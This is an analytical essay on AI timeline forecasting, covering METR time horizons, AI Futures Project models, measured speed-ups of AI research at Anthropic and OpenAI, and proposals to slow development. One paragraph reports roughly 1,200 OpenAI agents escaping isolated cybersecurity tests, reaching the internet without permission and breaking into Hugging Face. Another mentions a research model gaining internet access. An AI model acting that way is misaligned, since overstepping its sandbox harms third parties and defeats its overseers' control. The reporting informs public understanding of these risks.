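Chan and colleagues take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion inside a company, but acknowledge that even AI better than people at everything might not greatly speed up technological progress. Scientists would still have to wait for experiments, manufacturers would need specialised materials, and both would have to comply with regulations.

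Testing and approval could limit how much AI speeds up medicine. If a drug took four years to discover and eight years to test and approve, making discovery instantaneous would still leave the eight years, so the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast. AI could also help by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail or by supplying many more of them at once. The first new drugs would still arrive slowly, but many might follow together.

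Kapoor and colleagues ask whether clinical trials could be shortened by replacing some of the testing with computer simulations or by changing how regulators work. The AI Futures Project expects delays to shrink, partly because superintelligence could help cut red tape, but concedes that building robots and refitting factories faces more barriers than office work. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* is more doubtful that better AI will remove such barriers.

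Harm may spread faster than benefits. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture each dose of vaccine and give it to a patient. Harm can also occur before a product launch. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that risks, like benefits, arise when companies deploy AI rather than when they develop it.

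Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the better case on how quickly AI will change medicine, manufacturing and living standards, but the AI Futures Project is more convincing on whether slow adoption elsewhere would prevent an intelligence explosion inside an AI company. Superhuman AI researchers could exist for some time while productivity figures remain ordinary.

### Slowing down on purpose

Society can also deliberately delay advanced AI. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. Several other AI leaders joined his call that weekend, according to the Los Angeles Times.

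There was little sign of a slowdown over the following weeks. KSL reported that METR, using company data up to late October, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Six weeks is too short to judge the appeal's effect, and Amodei was addressing the whole industry. But each company has a reason to wait for the others, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

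On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The two pauses covered about 25 days at one company, so they are unlikely to shift an industry-wide forecast by more than a few weeks. OpenAI also now requires a safety review before staff can use a new research model, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That rule may have a more lasting effect, because in an intelligence explosion the delay would recur with every generation of models.

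Near-term forecasts mostly leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. When the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, they assumed that no company or government would deliberately slow development. Mowshowitz attached the same condition to his forecast for 2028. Readers who think a slowdown is likely therefore have reason to expect later dates. For example, suppose someone gives such an AI a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If they also think a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, their overall forecast would be 50%.

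Some people who expect rapid progress do not want to slow it. An OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, but objects to treating every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. The employee argues that such broad restrictions would hold back medicine, economic growth and national security.

Congress had passed no limit on the pace of AI progress by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but companies can use unreleased models for research. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government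 limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.

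## How forecasters calculate a date

Whether rules that start in July 2028 would come too late depends on when AI automates its own development. Cotra's 2020 forecast started from the computing power of brains. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the forecast was close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies software efficiency by less than 4 and the higher one by 243. Many forecasters now start from what models can already do and how fast that is changing, which they most often measure with METR's time horizon.

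### From task times to a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a task length of two hours. An AI agent attempts the same task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

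chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)

When the task length equals the horizon, the chance of success is 50%. The number b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the chance reaches 80% at a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under seven hours.

The curve averages over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

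METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), which covered 170 tasks and 13 models going back to 2019. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported that, on that trend, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

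In January 2026 METR enlarged the test to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the new figures, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' compute.

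That slowdown had not appeared by November 20, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest figures. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

In January 2026, Cotra had tested this kind of extrapolation by forecasting the figure for the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The November figure is close to the original median, although METR obtained it with different tasks.

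### Extending the line

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster chooses a target length, counts the doublings needed to reach it, and multiplies by the doubling time. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, it takes 2.6 doublings to reach a working month, which is 6.2 times as long, and 6.2 doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 74 times as long.

| Target at 50% success | Doublings needed | If horizons double every 3.6 months | If they double every 7 months |
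|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 to 10 months, about September 2027 | 18 months, about June 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months, autumn 2028 | 43 to 44 months, mid-2030 |

Requiring 80% success adds two doublings if b is 1. With a doubling time of seven months, the forecast date for a working year at 80% is then about September 2031, four years after the earliest date in the table, although both dates start from the same 27-hour measurement.

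The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a partial check on the doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Among models that METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon has corresponded to a rise of about five points. The two rates imply doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's figure.

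The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ECI is also built from benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that score highest on the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Why no horizon marks an automated researcher

The calculation needs a target time horizon, and nobody knows which one to use. METR's testers come to each task with little background, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time. A company that wanted to replace its researchers would need AI that could do work that takes an experienced employee a month, which may correspond to a horizon much longer than a month on METR's scale.

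Research also requires judgement, which the tasks mostly don't test. In November, METR included a few open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design tests that METR itself could use. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found none of the designs good enough to use, although the best model came close to that standard. METR has too few such tasks to say how fast models are improving at them.

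In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) are unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. After Claude Opus 4.6 appeared, Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one year. At the four-month doubling time he was then using, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will get faster. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon becomes infinite, but steady doubling would never make it infinite. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 36 months. The horizon reaches one working year after about 17 months, compared with 22 under steady doubling, and a hundred working years after 27 months, compared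 with 46. The longer the horizon a forecaster thinks necessary, the more the date depends on this assumption.

METR has defended its use of steady exponential growth. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because the data showed no sign of slowing. But the exponential trend may not hold once AI does much of the research, so the AI Futures Project tries to simulate that change directly.

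### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, simulates a leading AI company. In the simulation, researchers and AI systems run experiments whose results make the software more efficient, which increases the effective compute available for the next AI systems. Those systems code better and have better research taste, so the company learns more from later experiments. Running the simulation many times with different values for uncertain quantities produces a range of dates. The group acknowledges that only some of these values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

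The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The date for this originally depended on extending METR's trend to a chosen horizon. Growth in staff and chips may slow during this stage, which would delay the date, while AI's help with research brings it forward. In the second stage, AI's research taste rises to match the best human researcher's, making it a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). How long that takes depends mainly on how much automated coding speeds up research and how good the AI's taste already is. The third stage begins once people are no longer needed. Progress then accelerates without extra chips only if AI's taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

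By August 2026 the forecasters had added two ways to estimate when AI will automate coding. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

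The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4, which is probably too high. This method's advantage is that its target is much less uncertain than a time horizon. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging.

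### How the forecasts moved

By the time *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario was still set in 2027 because he considered that the single most likely year. His colleagues' medians were later.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
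|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The timelines lengthened in December 2025 mostly because the model changed. The new version put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Lifland then added about a year and a half to his own model result, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data.

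New evidence played a larger part in the shortening that followed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited METR's revised test and three new models that continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Coding agents had also quickly become popular. Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

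Even in August the ranges were very wide. Lifland's central 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so his median of January 2030 gave little indication of his uncertainty. The November change was still large, and it came less than three months after the forecasts it revised. It moved the date earlier even though an SAR is a more demanding milestone. Lifland had expected unknown mistakes to make the model's dates too early, but the mistake found in November had made them too late.

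The group has also compared *AI 2027*'s predictions with actual events. The predictions for 2025 came true at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the superhuman coder that the scenario places in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would arrive after about 35 months, around March 2028. By August 2026, the group put the pace at 70% to 90%.

The overall score of 65% hides large differences between the predictions. Second Thoughts points out that benchmark scores and data centre construction account for much of it, while coding uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Revenue had reached 80%, and one of the scenario's authors replied that it had since passed the prediction. The score is therefore good evidence that the scenario's authors anticipated the industry's growth, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI will replace researchers, because uplift was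 the measure closest to that question.

### The November extrapolations

The forecasters moved their dates after METR estimated how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues then used six methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at the recent rate until it matches the best human researcher | July or September 2027 |
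| Labour uplift | The productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI's share of Anthropic's research and development tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each further point speeds up research by a growing factor | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software improvements alone are enough to sustain an acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
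| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's estimate are realistic | February 2027 |

The research taste method gives July 2027 if the forecasters use their best guess for each quantity and September 2027 if they allow for uncertainty. It assumes no further acceleration, so the date would still fall in 2027 even if AI's contribution to research stopped growing. But it relies on a scale of research taste that nobody can measure directly.

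Labour uplift gives the latest date. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the forecast too early, but the method also leaves out the effect of automation on the pace of progress. Uplift per ECI point gives July if AI contributed almost nothing twelve months earlier, because its contribution must have grown very quickly since, and December if the staff reports are accurate.

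Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements can accelerate without more chips, and the group infers that an SAR would arrive within that year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agreed that AI would automate its own research sooner than he had thought, but he considered an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely than before. He wrote that it "could go either way" and considered himself less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

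The filtered model gives the earliest date and may be the least reliable method. The forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Such a speed-up was rare in the unfiltered model, so the February median comes from a small, unusual set of runs. In the typical run in that set, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. If the model has the wrong structure, choosing the runs that fit one observation will not correct it. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

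Most of the methods give 2027, but they share much of their evidence. Several depend on Anthropic's staff reports or internal figures, or on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted from that assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An error in these sources would move several of the dates together.

### Clean tasks, few testers and wide error bars

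Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's original test gives almost no evidence of whether AI will replace skilled workers, because a computer scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, and mistakes rarely do lasting harm. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning how closely they resembled difficult real work, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. That result dates from the 2025 paper, when the best horizon was about an hour, so it shows that messy tasks were harder but not how well models do now.

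Witkin's more serious complaint is about the human times. METR based the times for 97 of its tasks on 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by people recruited mainly through its employees' contacts. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it also paid bonuses for speed. The tasks came from a larger collection, about a third of which had solutions online that models could have seen during training.

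METR accepts some of this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It also thinks the times it records for humans are probably longer than experts who know the job would need. It describes its testers as skilled professionals averaging about five years of relevant experience. It reports similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points.

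The effect of the timing problem depends on whether METR's testers were too slow by the same factor on every task. If that factor were two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same, so the forecast date would move by one doubling, or 3.6 months. If the factor grew with task length, the error would matter more because it would make the trend too steep, and three testers per task are too few to rule that out.

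Forecasters also can't tell whether a model that solves nearly everything in the test has a horizon just above the longest task or far beyond it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the current pace, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

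Harder tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs. For the harder set of tasks it introduced in November, METR mostly estimated how long people would take. The 27-hour figure therefore avoids the old test's ceiling but is based on less direct evidence of human times.

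### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam checked the trend against real tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google had given to AI. At 80% success, he found time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. The estimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

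Part of the gap was expected, because researchers had estimated that an expert who knows the work might finish up to ten times faster than METR's testers. That leaves a factor of three or four to explain. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly, in which case the delay would keep getting longer.

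His conclusion depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published success rates for tasks of two to four and four to eight hours gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, almost no growth. The same curves put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. These figures are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, but they suggest that agents became much better at long tasks while still failing on many short ones.

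The relevant success rate depends on how a company uses its agents. If people can easily check the results and discard the failures, 50% may be enough. If each step of a project builds on the last, frequent failures on short tasks could hold up the whole project. Changes in the mix of tasks may also hide some progress. OpenAI warns that staff may have delegated different tasks as the models improved.

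Even the more favourable figure gives a later date than METR's trend. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks kept doubling every five months, it would reach a working month in about spring 2029, compared with September 2027 on METR's tasks. The system in 2029 would also be more capable, because it could do work that takes a month for someone who already knows the job.

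## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on how much AI already helps the companies that build it. Those companies publish both the share of their code that AI writes and their employees' estimates of labour uplift, which is how many times more productive AI makes the people who use it. These numbers can both be large even if AI barely speeds up overall progress.

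If a researcher spends 40% of each week coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, coding then takes 4% of the original week. The other work still takes 60%, so the same output needs 64% of the time. The uplift is 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6, even if AI writes every line. If coding took no time, the uplift would still be only about 1.7.

Progress speeds up by less than this because it also needs compute. Suppose, for example, that software research and larger training runs each supply half of all progress, and that the output of software research grows as the square root of labour when the stock of chips is fixed. An uplift of 1.6 then makes software research 1.25 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

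### Anthropic's figures on code and delegated work

Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's new code and has greatly increased how much code the company produces. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

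Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes did not save four years of labour.

In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa worked out what an eightfold rise in code might imply. The amount of code equals the speed of coding multiplied by the time people spend on it. If code is of little use without other work to match it, researchers will shift their time to that work as coding gets easier. Coding would then have to be at least 23 times faster to produce eight times the code in about a third of the former time. If extra code is valuable in itself, people will keep coding, and a much smaller speed-up would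 be enough. Kwa's models put researchers' uplift above 2, but some colleagues disagreed.

Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as engineering. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

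The effect on productivity depends on how much time people still spend on each kind of work. If the 26% that AI leads took no human time and nothing else changed, Anthropic's staff would work 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time they spend on the 64% where it only collaborates, they would work 2.4 times as fast. Both estimates assume that the percentages are shares of the time people would have needed without AI. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

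### Employees' estimates and METR's trials

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from about the same time, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. It was written before Mythos was announced, which may explain part of the difference.

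By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Much of this data came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

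METR had raised similar objections before. It reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions (METR, 2026). Only 16 people took part, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

METR distrusts such answers partly because of a trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

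The developers therefore misjudged their time by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of the same size would reduce the Anthropic estimates from 4 to 2.7 and from 12 to 8. The true error could be larger or smaller, since few people clearly remember how long such work would take without AI after they stop working that way.

The slowdown is out of date. METR's follow-up, which METR (2026) described in February, found that people from the first trial finished about 18% sooner with AI and new recruits about 4% sooner. Those results correspond to the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 that METR considered too low. By then the experiment no longer worked well. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that developers had become unwilling to work without AI, which left no good comparison group. Timing single tasks had also become less informative because developers' way of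 working had changed so much. For example, if someone has several agents working at once, it is unclear how much of that person's time to count towards each task.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey asking technical workers how much AI increased the value of what they produced. Value is closer to what a company cares about than speed is, but the answers are still self-reports.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

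For its assessment of Anthropic, METR could look at how quickly the models themselves were improving. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

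The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Scores from unreleased models raised the estimate. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, and their scores are above the trend for public models. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a technical report published with the model, had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 without the newest scores.

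METR combined the index with its other evidence and estimated an overall speed-up of 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the bottom of METR's range is the top of his.

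### Other possible causes

Because Anthropic's progress has diminishing returns and relies on compute, METR had reason to expect that doubling its pace would probably take a remarkable increase in some other input. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, was not the cause.

METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, METR reasoned that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted.

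AI's contribution, by contrast, kept growing. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One said that people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. Staff said that most of the benefit still came from AI assisting people, although there were early signs of AI making research contributions by itself. From this evidence, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it called the guess substantially uncertain.

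The argument from persistence is weaker than it seems, because a new training method can also speed up progress for a long time. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability have accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If Anthropic made a similar advance in late 2025, its models could have kept improving faster with little help from AI in the research. METR saw internal data on the company's training methods and may have had good reasons to reject this explanation, but outsiders cannot check them.

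### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

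METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Publishing everything would not have settled the matter either, because much of the unpublished evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

The public evidence supports a range of answers. METR's estimate of the acceleration from the index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, with most versions near 2. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump lowers the estimate to about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. If so, Ord's objection weakens METR's conclusion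 less, but the conclusion then depends mostly on redacted evidence.

The earlier growth rate may also have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. If Anthropic's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9, but if a more typical earlier pace would have been 13.5 points, the ratio is only 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's ratio may be higher because it had been catching up with its rivals, or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than theirs. In the second case, the comparison with other developers may understate Anthropic's progress.

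AECI also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. Models may have improved much less at work that requires judgement, and research includes a lot of it. But the index can also understate progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though models began to solve famous open problems in 2026. METR also said it might have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates had recently risen again and further automation could increase the pace.

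METR considered whether algorithmic ideas, training compute, compute for experiments or data would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, and found that none would. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times in eleven weeks as Anthropic supplied more detail. Another month of access could easily change it again.

All of this concerns one company. Toner and colleagues say public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases, so there is no good basis for assuming that AI speeds up research as much at other companies.

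### AI's share of the acceleration

The AI Futures Project puts the speed-up due to AI at 1.7. METR's published figures lead to the same number. Growth on the index rose from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.72, and AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same sum gives 1.2 and 2.6. (The 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card is a different quantity, the whole acceleration from every cause.)

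These figures compare Anthropic in 2026 with Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, when its researchers already had some help from AI. A comparison with no AI at all would give somewhat higher figures.

They also offer a rough check on what employees report. Under the assumptions used at the start, software research supplies half of progress and grows as the square root of labour. AI can then make overall progress 1.7 times as fast only if software research runs 2.4 times as fast. That requires a labour uplift of nearly 6, half the twelvefold uplift staff reported in October. If research output grows only as the cube root of labour, the required uplift is about 14, more than staff reported. The staff reports could therefore be roughly right or far too high, depending on how much labour alone contributes to research.

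### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. By that point, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. When METR ran the calculation on the company's private numbers, it got 1.97, according to Rodriguez. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

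On November 10, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says the model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the filing also considers models Anthropic has not yet built.

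## Whether AI can do research as well as write code

Anthropic's staff told METR in interviews that AI still mostly assisted people. Assistance can speed a company up a great deal, but the pace then depends on how many good questions people can think of and how many results they can check. To do without those people, AI would have to choose a question, design an experiment that could answer it, build and run the experiment, and judge the result. In 2026 AI agents could often build and run experiments by themselves, but people still chose most of the questions and decided which results to believe.

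### Research tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI used the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

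The definition of an intern does not specify how often the system must succeed. In November OpenAI estimated that in October agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. An assistant that fails this often can still be useful, but somebody has to notice which assignments failed.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the figures below for technical questions and training environments.

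| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models and serves them to users | 25% |

Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of building tasks between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If it used the same method again, the rate for analysis may be too high, because a wrong interpretation is harder to spot than a program that crashes.

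Deciding what to work on is a small part of what agents do. OpenAI sorted their output with a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI R&D into more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every group between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. That share is a crude measure, since a plan that directs months of work may fill one page while the code for it fills thousands.

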